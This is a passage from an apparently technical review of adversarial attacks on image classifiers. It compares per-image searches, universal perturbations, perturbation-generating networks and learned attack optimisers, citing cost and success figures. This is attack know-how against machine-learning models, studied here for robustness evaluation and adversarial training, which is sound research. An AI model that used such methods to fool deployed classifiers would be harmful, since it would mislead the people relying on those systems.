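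Some models let inputs interact by design. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the inputs it receives while in use, so attacking each image separately would ignore the effect one image can have on another. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that perturbs one set of images to change the model's answer on others in the same batch, with a penalty for changing its answers on other users' images. Because the attacker doesn't know which images will arrive together, the attack trains its perturbations on many randomly mixed batches.

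### Why the best answers are separate

For an ordinary classifier, the mathematics gives no reason to solve the images together. Suppose an attacker wants the smallest total distortion over N images:

minimise Σ_i ‖δ_i‖_p subject to g_i(x_i + δ_i) ≤ 0 and x_i + δ_i ∈ [0,1]^n for every i

Here g_i is the margin for image i's correct class. Any allowed solution must change the label of image i, so its i-th term is at least r(x_i), the minimum distance for that image, and the total is at least Σ r(x_i). Combining the N separate solutions satisfies every constraint and achieves this total, so the combination is jointly optimal.

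The same argument applies to the fixed-budget problem, where the highest total loss is the sum of each image's highest loss. It also applies to the robustness–perturbation curve, because each image's contribution depends only on its own minimum distance.

Attacking a set of images splits into a separate problem for each image only if the model is fixed, its output on one image doesn't depend on the others, and the attacker can choose each perturbation independently. Requiring one perturbation to work on every image breaks the last condition. Adversarial training changes the model, but the weights stay fixed while the attacker works on a batch, so the problems remain separate.

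A limit on total computation connects the images, because passes used on one are not available for another. AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, which leaves more passes for the harder images. Scionis and colleagues measured about 190 passes per image on models that AutoAttack fooled every time, and roughly 100 more for each percentage point of robust accuracy. AutoAttack still uses nothing from the images it has already fooled to attack the rest.

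Information from other images cannot lower the true minimum distance, but it can make the search faster. It can also help an attack find a smaller distance, since gradient attacks often miss the minimum. For example, in the one-pixel network with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.9, descent from t = 0.5 ends at 0.9, a distance of 0.4. If the attacker has already attacked an image at t = 0.38, where descent leads to 0.3, starting the search for t = 0.5 from that result gives the true minimum distance of 0.2.

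Reusing an earlier result can also miss a closer adversarial example. If the earlier result was 0.9 and the new image is at t = 0.35, starting from 0.9 gives a distance of 0.55, while a fresh search finds the boundary at 0.3, a distance of 0.05. A careful attacker would run both searches and keep the closer result, which loses some of the saving from reuse.

### When an earlier direction works

Ignoring pixel limits, the best L2 perturbation for one input to a two-class linear classifier can be rescaled to attack any other input. The two-pixel classifier has margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4. At (0.6, 0.3) the margin is 1 and the best perturbation is (−0.12, 0.16). At (0.7, 0.4) the margin is 0.9, so the best perturbation is 0.9 times as long, or (−0.108, 0.144). The attacker needs one forward pass to measure the new margin, but no gradient. For images of the other class, the direction reverses. A linear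 classifier with ten classes has 45 such directions, ignoring sign, one for each pair of classes.

A network's gradient changes with the input, so the rule does not hold. The table uses the two-pixel network with the extra term 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.4), which bends the boundary. The last column shows how far each image must move if the attacker reuses the best direction for the image at (0.4, 0.2).

| Image | Margin | Best δ | Minimum distance | Distance in the reused direction |
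|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | (−0.096, 0.128) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 1.0 | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.224 | 0.333 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.200 | 0.333 |

The reused direction fools the network every time, but the perturbation is 49% too long at (0.6, 0.3) and 67% too long at (0.6, 0.6). For the image at (0.6, 0.6), a fresh gradient gives the exact answer and takes only two passes. An old direction is therefore a poor substitute for a new gradient here, though it could serve as a starting point.

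The weight c is easier to reuse. In the linear classifier, its critical value is 0.08 times the margin, or 0.072 for the image at (0.7, 0.4). Starting from 0.001, Carlini's program would need five searches to place this value between 0.055 and 0.0775. If it started from the previous image's 0.08, it could place the value between 0.07 and 0.075 in five searches. That would save about two of the program's nine searches, or 20,000 steps. The saving on a real network is uncertain because the best c can vary enormously between images.

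### The case against stateless attacks

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) consider this isolation a gap in the field. In *Adversarial Agents*, they call most existing attacks "stateless" because each input is treated as a separate optimisation problem, so the attacker cannot learn from experience. They give the example of an intruder who tries to evade a facial recognition system over a long period with limited access to it, and argue that what the intruder learns on some faces should help with others. They make the same criticism of earlier attacks based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because these also worked on each input independently.

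*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods that learn to predict the solutions to similar problems instead of solving each one from scratch. According to Amos, these methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary optimisation. They seem to suit an attacker with one classifier and thousands of images, because only the image and its label change from one problem to the next.

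Reusing information from earlier attacks helps more when that information is hard to obtain. A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient in two passes through the model, while a black-box attacker would need thousands of queries to estimate it by nudging each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image in turn. Experience that suggests where to look therefore helps the black-box attacker much more. Domico and colleagues' example and experiments all involve black-box attacks, so their criticism is much better supported for those attacks than for Carlini–Wagner or PGD.

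An attack that learns from earlier images also needs a set of them to train on. A stateless attack needs only the image being altered, which can come from any source. It can start from an X-ray or a plain grey square as readily as from a typical test photograph, while an attack trained on photographs of animals may do badly on the X-ray and the square. An attacker who wants to alter only one image would also have to do all the training for that image alone.

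*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, a learning-based attack that trains a new agent for every image. Krone and colleagues say that black-box attacks usually aim to produce independent perturbations with as few queries as possible, and that training an agent beforehand doesn't fit this goal. The agent's actor proposes perturbations, and a small network called the critic predicts how well each will work. After each query to the target model, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. It stops as soon as a perturbation fools the model.

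RIBA fooled a CIFAR-10 network on all 9,498 test images it had classified correctly. It used a median of 50 queries per image, compared with 67 for Square Attack. The average was 107 queries, which means more than 16,000 updates to an agent that RIBA then discards. Krone and colleagues accept this because they count queries, not the attacker's own computation.

RIBA also simplifies the agent in a way that rules out reuse. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent takes the current situation as input, but RIBA's actor and critic don't take the image as input, because each agent only deals with one image. The actor consists only of a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Attacking each image in isolation makes the learning problem smaller, but the agent has no way to adapt a perturbation to a different image.

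Another practical reason for isolation is that it lets an attacker process many images in parallel. If each image starts from the previous image's result, the attacker has to process them one at a time. Batching made Carlini and Wagner's attack 10 to 100 times faster, so a sequential attack would need to cut the number of steps by at least as much to finish sooner. However, an attacker could still process images in batches of 500 and use the results of one batch to start the next. A trained attack can also process a whole batch at once after training.

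A stateless attack also makes results easier to compare. If an attack improves from one image to the next, a classifier's measured robust accuracy may be lower on the last hundred test images than on the first hundred, even if the images are equally hard. A second laboratory that tests the images in a different order, or tests only some of them, may get a different figure. With a stateless attack, anyone can rerun the attack on a single disputed image and expect the same result, apart from variation caused by random starts.

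One forward pass shows whether an image fools the classifier, so checking each adversarial image is as easy for learned attacks as for per-input optimisation, although it is sometimes given as an advantage of the latter. After an unsuccessful per-input search, however, a researcher can look at the loss curve, add steps or try new starting points. If a learned attack fails, the cause may be the image, the training data or the trained attack itself, and more computation on that image may not help unless the researcher switches to per-input optimisation.

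### What 1,000 images cost

The total computation for a stateless attack is the computation per image times the number of images. The table compares several set-ups described earlier and the default settings of Carlini's program. Each gradient step counts as two passes.

| Set-up | Passes per image | Passes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner in 2016, 20 values of c, one target | 400,000 | 400 million |
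| Carlini–Wagner in 2016, 20 values of c, nine targets | 3.6 million | 3.6 billion |
| Carlini's program, 9 values of c, one target | 180,000 | 180 million |
| Scionis and colleagues in 2026, smallest mixture | 4,000 | 4 million |
| Scionis and colleagues in 2026, largest mixture | 12,000 | 12 million |
| AutoAttack at one budget, held-out models | 192 to 7,006 | 0.2 to 7 million |
| PGD, one run of 40 steps | 80 | 80,000 |

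The largest 2026 mixture takes about a thirty-third of the passes that Carlini and Wagner used for one target. The comparison is inexact because the 2016 settings were deliberately generous and the networks and goals were different. Still, the saving came from better searches on single images, with no information shared between images.

This also limits what reuse can save on a test set of this size. If training a learned attack takes more than 12 million passes, it will use more computation than running the largest mixture on 1,000 images, even if attacking them afterwards takes no further passes. Compared with a single PGD run, the limit is only 80,000 passes. A learned attack is more useful when the same model is attacked on millions of images, or when each query costs money or risks detection.

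Robustness benchmarks repeat the attack for each model and norm. Running the largest mixture on 30 models under four norms, with 1,000 images each, takes up to 1.44 billion passes. Adversarial training is even more demanding because it attacks the whole training set repeatedly. One round of Carlini's program on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 9 billion passes at its default settings, while Mądry and colleagues' seven-step method takes about 800,000, including the weight updates. Rony and colleagues therefore call the Carlini–Wagner attack impractical for training a robust model.

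### What does carry over

Researchers carry information from one image to the next through settings they choose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner, for example, chose the logit difference based on earlier test attacks, and this choice helped in attacking every later image. Carlini's program also has a default learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value for c, though according to its documentation, the starting value hardly matters if the search over c is long enough.

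Such settings can work well beyond the images used to choose them. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on one CIFAR-10 network and kept nearly all its settings for two ImageNet networks of different designs. The only setting they adjusted for a particular network was how to enlarge a small perturbation to fit a larger image. On one of the two, a vision transformer, RIBA needed 22.5% fewer queries at the median than competing attacks.

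The choice of attacks also carries over between models, as Scionis and colleagues found when they tested their mixtures on models they hadn't used for selection. But finding a good mixture takes a lot of computation. Their L2 pool allows 95 runs per image, counting targeted runs and restarts. At 1,000 passes per run, trying them all on 1,000 images for each of the 17 selection models takes up to 1.6 billion passes, about 135 times as many as using the largest mixture on one new model.

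Scionis and colleagues store the results of these runs, so adding an attack to the pool means running only that attack. They suggest that starting new runs from stored results would reduce computation further. Perturbations would then be passed between attacks as well as between settings, though presumably still on the same image.

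## One perturbation or one network for many inputs

Even with good settings and a well-chosen mixture of attacks, an attacker still has to run a separate search for each image. The attacker can avoid these searches by adding the same perturbation to every image, or by training a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. How well either method works depends on how much the perturbations for different images have in common.

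### One perturbation for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small perturbation that would change a network's answer on most natural images. For a budget ε and a target rate R, the perturbation δ has to satisfy two conditions:

- ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε
- label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) for at least a share R of all images x

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It doesn't depend on the correct labels, so an image the network already got wrong counts if its predicted label changes.

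Sharing δ across images combines their separate problems into one. A perturbation that fools every image in a set must be at least as long as the largest of their minimum distances, and it usually has to be longer. In the two-pixel network with the bent boundary, however, the images at (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) have minimum L2 distances of 0.160, 0.224 and 0.200, and the shortest perturbation that fools all three is (−0.2, 0.1), whose length of 0.224 equals the largest of those distances.

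Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build δ up from DeepFool's steps:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next training image x. If δ already changes its label, go on to the following image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + δ to find a short extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to δ.
4. Project δ onto the budget.
5. Keep going through the training images until δ fools the required share of them.

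If we ignore DeepFool's small final push, the first of the three images above gives δ = (−0.096, 0.128). With this δ added, the second image still has a margin of 0.312, so the algorithm adds (−0.104, 0). The result, (−0.2, 0.128), also fools the network on the third image and has a length of 0.237. If the algorithm takes the images in reverse order, it ends at (−0.248, 0.064), with a length of 0.256.

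The order of the training images also matters on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled them in five ways for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and got five different perturbations. The cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. The algorithm is designed to find a universal perturbation within the budget, not the shortest one.

### Fooling rates and distances

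Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They limited its size to 10 brightness levels in the L∞ norm or 2,000 in the L2 norm (about 7.8 when pixels run from 0 to 1). The table gives the fooling rates.

| Network | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
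| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates are at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the images used to compute the perturbations. A weaker attack needs far fewer images. A perturbation computed from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set, although those images covered at most half of the 1,000 classes. According to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, about 2,000 images are enough for a fooling rate of 50%.

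Once the attacker has the perturbation, altering a new image takes one addition and no passes through the network, but the perturbation is much longer than a per-input attack would need. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs an L2 length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. In theory, that length is roughly the length of the shortest perturbation that works on the image, multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values. With about 150,000 pixel values, the square root is about 388, so the shortest perturbation has a length of around 52. The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, nearly 40 times as long.

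The gap seems smaller under L∞. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack changed ImageNet photographs by about one brightness level, compared with 10 levels for the universal perturbation, although they attacked a different network. Both comparisons may exaggerate how much larger a shared perturbation must be, because a smaller universal perturbation may exist.

A universal perturbation therefore gives a much looser upper bound on an image's minimum distance than a per-input attack does. A network could resist universal perturbations well and still be very easy to fool with perturbations computed for each image.

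### Why one perturbation can fool so many images

The number of classes is part of the explanation. With a two-class linear classifier, any perturbation that pushes one class's images towards the boundary pushes the other class's images away from it. If the classifier assigns half the images to each class, no shared perturbation can fool more than half of them. With 1,000 classes, a perturbation that pushes every image towards one label could fool all the images that don't already have that label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something close to this on GoogLeNet, where the perturbation moved images from most classes to a few dominant labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

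The boundaries near different images must also face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet by computing a minimal L2 perturbation for each of many validation images. Such a perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They scaled the perturbations to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix.

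The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the columns concentrate along a few perpendicular directions. If all the columns lay along one line, as they do for a two-class linear classifier, only one singular value would be above zero. If the columns were random, the singular values would fall slowly. On CaffeNet they fell quickly, which suggests that most of the perturbations lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

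Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random perturbation from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and tested it on images they hadn't used to find the subspace. The table compares three perturbations of length 2,000 on CaffeNet.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction among all pixel values | 10% |
| Random direction in the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
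| Universal perturbation from the algorithm | 85% |

A rough calculation gives a figure close to the 38% in the middle row. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions typically has a component of 200 units, positive or negative, along any fixed line. If the shortest route to the boundary lies in the subspace and is 52 units long, a random vector reaches the boundary about 40% of the time. In the full space of 150,000 pixel values, the typical component is only about 5 units, so the 10% of images that a fully random direction fools must be unusually close to a boundary. The calculation treats the boundaries as flat and ignores all but the nearest class, so the close match may be partly luck.

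The subspace also explains why the algorithm needs so few training images, since 500 images can be enough to identify most of its 100 directions. A single direction still may not work for every image. The subspace contains many different perturbations, and an attack computed separately for each image can use one suited to that image.

Removing the shared directions is difficult. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half the images. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the updated network. It fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7% before the extra training. When they repeated the procedure, the fooling rate was 80.0%.

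### Universal perturbations without images

Some methods find a universal perturbation from the network alone. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute a perturbation for each class as a linear function of the network's weights, without training images or iterative search. These perturbations fool ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images. These rates are well below those in the first table, but they show that much of the vulnerability that different images share can be computed from the weights.

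*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes another method, FG-UAP, which uses "neural collapse", in which a trained network's internal activations for images of the same class gather around the class's average. A perturbation that moves one of these images out of its class is therefore likely to move many of the others too.

Universal attacks remain harder to construct than per-input ones because they must work on images the attacker hasn't seen. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that fitting δ to a fixed network and training set limits how well it generalises. Their method changes both the network's weights and the training data while optimising δ.

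### Features in superposition

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why perturbations share structure. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one feature also changes the readings of others. An attacker can use this interference to raise one class's score and lower another's.

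They first studied small linear networks that compress the input x into m hidden values, h = W_e x, and then compute a score for each of K classes, with m smaller than K. If w_a and w_b are the weights that turn h into the scores of classes a and b, the L2 perturbation that best raises b's score relative to a's is:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

The image doesn't appear in this formula, so every attack from class a to class b has the same best direction. The best directions for all pairs of classes lie in a space of at most m dimensions. With 90 classes and 30 hidden values, for instance, the best directions for all 4,005 pairs fit in 30 dimensions. This is an exact version of the shared subspace that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found on CaffeNet.

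PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's. This close agreement is not surprising, since the network is linear.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which are not linear, by inserting a narrow layer before the output. They used the last layer's weights to predict how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes not directly involved in the attack. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two values, and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-value network is unusual because so few values feed its last layer that a push towards one class almost determines what happens to the others. It was also less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the wider version.

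The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training can therefore produce at least some of this structure.

These correlations concern class scores, and two images may need different pixel changes to produce the same change in scores. The results therefore explain shared structure near a network's output better than they explain shared pixel perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, and accept that other causes may matter more in some networks.

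### Networks that generate perturbations

A generator network takes an image and outputs an altered version of it, so the perturbation can depend on the image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate generator G for each target class t. They held the classifier f fixed and adjusted the generator's weights to minimise the following sum over the training images:

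Σ_i [ β · L2(G(x_i), x_i) + L2(f(G(x_i)), r(f(x_i), t)) ]

The first term, weighted by β, keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's probabilities towards a chosen set, r. To construct r, Baluja and Fischer set the target's probability to 1.5 times the largest original probability, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the classifier gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 and the target is "fox", r is 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52. Keeping the other classes in their original order should require a smaller change to the image than setting the target's probability to 1.

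This is a penalty method like Carlini and Wagner's, but it optimizes the generator's weights, which all images share. All images therefore also share a single β, while Carlini and Wagner search for a separate constant c for each image.

On MNIST, the strongest of three generator designs reached the target on 69.1% of digits with β = 0.010, 84.1% with 0.005 and 95.9% with 0.001. The altered digits looked less like the originals as β fell. Baluja and Fischer also applied all ten generators of another design to each of 1,000 digits, and all ten succeeded on only 283. Carlini and Wagner's attack on their own MNIST networks reached its target every time.

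For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer compared two kinds of generator. One rebuilds the whole image, and the other outputs a perturbation to add to the original. The table gives success rates on 1,000 validation images for one design trained both ways.

| Target class | Generator rebuilds the image | Generator outputs a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 83.0% | 66.0% |
| Soccer ball | 92.1% | 56.5% |
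| Volcano | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| Zebra | 88.2% | 43.2% |

The output of the generators that produce a perturbation depended little on the image. They produced nearly the same perturbation in the same place every time, and some of those trained to target "soccer ball" drew part of a ball in a corner. So training a generator that could adapt to each image can still result in something close to a universal perturbation.

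The generators that rebuilt the image adapted their changes to it, often placing them around edges and other fine detail. However, they also smoothed the image, because their designs reproduced sharp edges poorly. Some of their distortion is therefore reconstruction error that does not help fool the classifier. A per-input attack has no such error because it starts from the original pixels.

### The cost of training a generator

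A trained generator alters images without using the target classifier, but training the generator requires running the classifier many times. Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet generator on 6,400 batches of 20 images. Each image needs one forward pass through the classifier for the original and a forward and a backward pass for the altered version, so training one generator takes about 384,000 passes.

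A 40-step PGD run takes 80 passes per image, so the generator saves passes only after about 4,800 images. It breaks even after 96 images against the smallest attack mixture from Scionis and colleagues, which takes 4,000 passes per image. These figures exclude the computation inside the generator, the search for good training settings, and the difference in attack strength. They also cover only one target class. Training a separate generator for each ImageNet class would take about 384 million passes, as many as 4.8 million PGD runs.

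### Generators aimed at other models

Many generators target models whose gradients the attacker can't compute. AdvGAN trains its generator alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish altered images from real ones. Training the generator to fool the discriminator as well as the classifier pushes it towards realistic images.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, argue that such generators are limited in strength because they usually produce a perturbation in a single iteration. Their version refines its output over several iterations. It produced up to 335.5 adversarial images per second for the Inception-v3 network, and they report that it outperformed other black-box attacks. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes SPARK, a generator for attacking models that process both images and text. SPARK takes a source image and a target image, and refines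 a perturbation meant to make the model represent the source like the target.

A generator may transfer to other models better than PGD because it avoids perturbations that exploit peculiarities of the network it was trained against, yet fail on many images where PGD would succeed against that network. Strength against the training network doesn't ensure transfer either. One of Baluja and Fischer's MNIST generators reached its target 82.5% of the time on the classifier it was trained against, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. Universal perturbations transferred better in the ImageNet experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, where a perturbation computed for one network fooled the other five on 39% to 74% of images.

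### The amortisation gap

A generator is an amortised attack because it pays for training once and spreads that cost over later images. The amortisation gap is what it loses by answering without a search. For a fixed-budget attack with loss L, the gap on one image is:

gap(x) = max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) − L(x + G(x), y)

Here G(x) is the generated perturbation. The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and generate more like it. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) defines it as the extra error from using the learned model's answer instead of the best answer for each sample.

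Since nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, researchers compare the generator with a per-input search. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for an attack that learns a distribution of perturbations. The attack gives every pixel value its own mean and spread, draws a random u from the resulting distribution, and changes the pixel value by ε·tanh(u), which keeps the change within an L∞ budget of ε. One version optimises the means and spreads separately for each image, while the amortised version trains a generator to output them. Because both choose from the same family of distributions, most of the difference between them should come from amortisation.

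The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Dong and colleagues trained a new generator for each classifier. The last three classifiers had been trained with their own method, adversarial distributional training, which uses one of these learned distributions as the attack. The gap is accuracy under the generator's attack minus accuracy under the per-image search.

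| Classifier's training | 20-step PGD | Per-image search | Generator | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.24 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 50.03% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 0.49 |
| Distributional, per-image search | 52.18% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 0.75 |
| Distributional, generator | 51.95% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 1.23 |
| Distributional, generator with random input | 52.28% | 51.46% | 52.76% | 1.30 |

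On the ordinary classifier, PGD succeeded on every image, while the generator failed on about one in eleven. Testing that classifier with only the generator would therefore give a robust accuracy of 9% when the true figure is zero. On the PGD-trained classifier, the two attacks' success rates differed by less than half a percentage point. Dong and colleagues call the generators comparable to PGD in strength, which is fair for the four defended classifiers but overstates how well the generator did on the ordinary one.

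The generator may be far from the true optimum even when the measured gap is small. When Dong and colleagues counted the classifier as fooled on an image if any of six other attacks succeeded, the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 48.26%. Single PGD runs and the generator both missed some of those images.

### Where the gap comes from

Dong and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to learn a suitable distribution for every image. Results on variational autoencoders, in which an encoder replaces the per-sample search, are consistent with this. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that a larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap, and that the gap was larger relative to other errors on CIFAR than on MNIST. An adversarial generator has a different task, but it seems reasonable to expect network size and image complexity to matter there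 too.

Even a large generator may fail on some images because the best perturbation can change abruptly between similar ones. In the one-pixel network with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.9, the nearest boundary to t = 0.59 is 0.3, so the best perturbation is −0.29. The nearest boundary to t = 0.61 is 0.9, so the best perturbation is +0.29. Neural networks normally give continuous outputs, so a generator that matches both values must output a perturbation close to zero for some image in between, and that image stays correctly classified. A per-input search avoids this problem because it finds each image's perturbation separately.

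The training method can make this worse. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate the perturbations an existing attack had found for audio recordings. They warn that an attack with random choices can return different perturbations for the same input, so the network has no single answer to learn. At t = 0.6, for example, an attack with random starts may return −0.3 on some runs and +0.3 on others. If the two are equally common, the prediction with the lowest squared error is zero, which leaves the input unchanged. Baluja and Fischer's training avoids this averaging because it scores an altered image by the classifier's output, so either solution can score well. Their network may still have difficulty fitting the jump between neighbouring images.

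### When a small gap is acceptable

Adversarial training needs many perturbations, but none has to be the best possible. Dong and colleagues' per-image version takes seven steps with five random samples each, so it computes 35 gradients per image for every update of the classifier. The generator version uses one sample and updates the generator and the classifier together. The table compares the resulting classifiers' accuracy against all six attacks.

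| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy against all six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% |
| Distributional, per-image search | 86.89% | 50.56% |
| Distributional, generator | 87.82% | 50.04% |

Replacing the search with a generator lowered robust accuracy by about half a point, but the result was still better than PGD training. The generator's errors matter less during training because it keeps training as the classifier changes and processes each training image many times. In a robustness evaluation, every image the generator misses counts as a success for the classifier.

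## Attacks that learn from earlier attacks

Unlike generators, some attacks still search on each new image, but they use earlier images to learn how to search, for example which way to step, which attacks to combine or which pixels to try.

### A learned replacement for the sign step

At every step, PGD moves each pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) first showed that this rule could be improved by adding a line search, which tries a large step and keeps halving it until the loss rises enough. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, this lowered accuracy under attack from 87.33% to 86.09%. But every trial step needs another forward pass, so they then looked for a rule that could choose good steps without trying several.

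They reasoned that the attacks on a training set are very similar problems, and that a rule for them doesn't have to work on any others. Their rule is a small recurrent network, which keeps a hidden state h from one step to the next. For a pixel value with gradient g, it computes:

h ← tanh(U·g + W·h), step = tanh(V·h)

The attack adds the step to the pixel value and projects the image back onto the budget, as PGD does. (In the published formulas the step uses the state from before the update, which would make the first step zero.)

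The state h holds ten numbers, so U and V have ten weights each and W has 100, for a total of 120. All pixel values share these weights, but each has its own state, so two values with different gradient histories can move differently. For every new image, the attack resets the states to zero and keeps only the weights.

A version with a single hidden number shows how memory affects the step size. Let U = 1, W = 0.5 and V = 0.04, and suppose the gradient is 1 for three steps and then −1 because the pixel has overshot. The steps are 0.030, 0.035, 0.036 and −0.020. They grow while the gradient keeps its direction and shrink after it reverses. Auto-PGD also combines momentum with shorter steps, but its designers chose those rules by hand.

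Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks usually have. If the search had reached a maximum, with a zero gradient and a zero state, a constant term would push the image away from it.

They trained the rule together with the classifier. For each batch, they ran ten attack steps, then adjusted the rule's 120 weights to raise the loss and the classifier's weights to lower it. They weighted the loss after step t by t, so the last step counted most but earlier steps also contributed. An earlier learned attack, a convolutional generator called L2LDA, has 500,944 weights and took 1,972 seconds per training epoch, compared with 269 for the recurrent rule.

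### Fewer steps for nearly the same result

The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers under attacks with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and altered images.

| Classifier and training | PGD, 10 steps | Learned rule, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack, 100 steps |
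|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, PGD | 42.32% | 41.07% | 40.75% | 42.26% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 48.83% | 48.38% | 48.30% | 45.94% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 46.64% | 45.41% | 45.13% | 46.64% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 54.28% | 53.00% | 52.68% | 53.68% |

With ten steps, the learned rule achieved 80% to 85% of the improvement that PGD got from taking 100 steps instead of ten. With 40 steps, it reached 40.70% and 48.27% on the two VGG-16 classifiers, slightly below 100-step PGD. The rule was trained alongside a different classifier, so it wasn't specific to one set of weights.

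In the second row, a hand-designed attack with a different loss lowered accuracy to 45.94%, well below anything the learned rule achieved. A better way of increasing the loss doesn't help much when a higher loss is a poor indicator of misclassification.

Stronger attacks during training also produced somewhat more robust classifiers. Replacing PGD with the learned rule raised the lowest accuracy under any attack Xiong and Hsieh tried from 40.75% to 42.89% for VGG-16 and from 45.13% to 45.98% for Wide ResNet. But it also roughly doubled the training time per epoch. Both methods used ten attack steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether PGD would have done as well with the same computing time.

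### Testing the rule on new defences

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a learned rule for measuring robustness. The rule is also a recurrent network that works on each pixel value separately. It has two layers of 20 units and outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the attack multiplies by a fixed step size.

They made two changes to the training. Once a pixel reaches the edge of the budget, the projection holds it there, and the gradient that should teach the rule becomes zero. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the projection during the backward pass, much as an attacker can ignore a defence's rounding step. They also keep the rule close to PGD by subtracting a penalty from its training objective:

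0.1 · ‖step − sign(G)‖₂²

If the gradient's signs are (1, −1, 1) and the rule outputs (0.9, −0.8, 0.2), the penalty is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64) = 0.069. The rule can depart from the sign step, but only where the resulting increase in loss outweighs the penalty. Training with the penalty converged faster and produced a stronger attack.

The next table gives accuracy after 20 steps for four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Every attack used the negative margin as its loss, and Yang and colleagues trained a separate rule for each classifier. The convolutional network in the fourth column takes the gradient and outputs a direction.

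| Classifier | PGD | PGD with momentum | Convolutional network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.73% | 59.27% | 59.42% | 58.57% |
| Pre-training | 56.77% | 57.12% | 57.40% | 56.63% |
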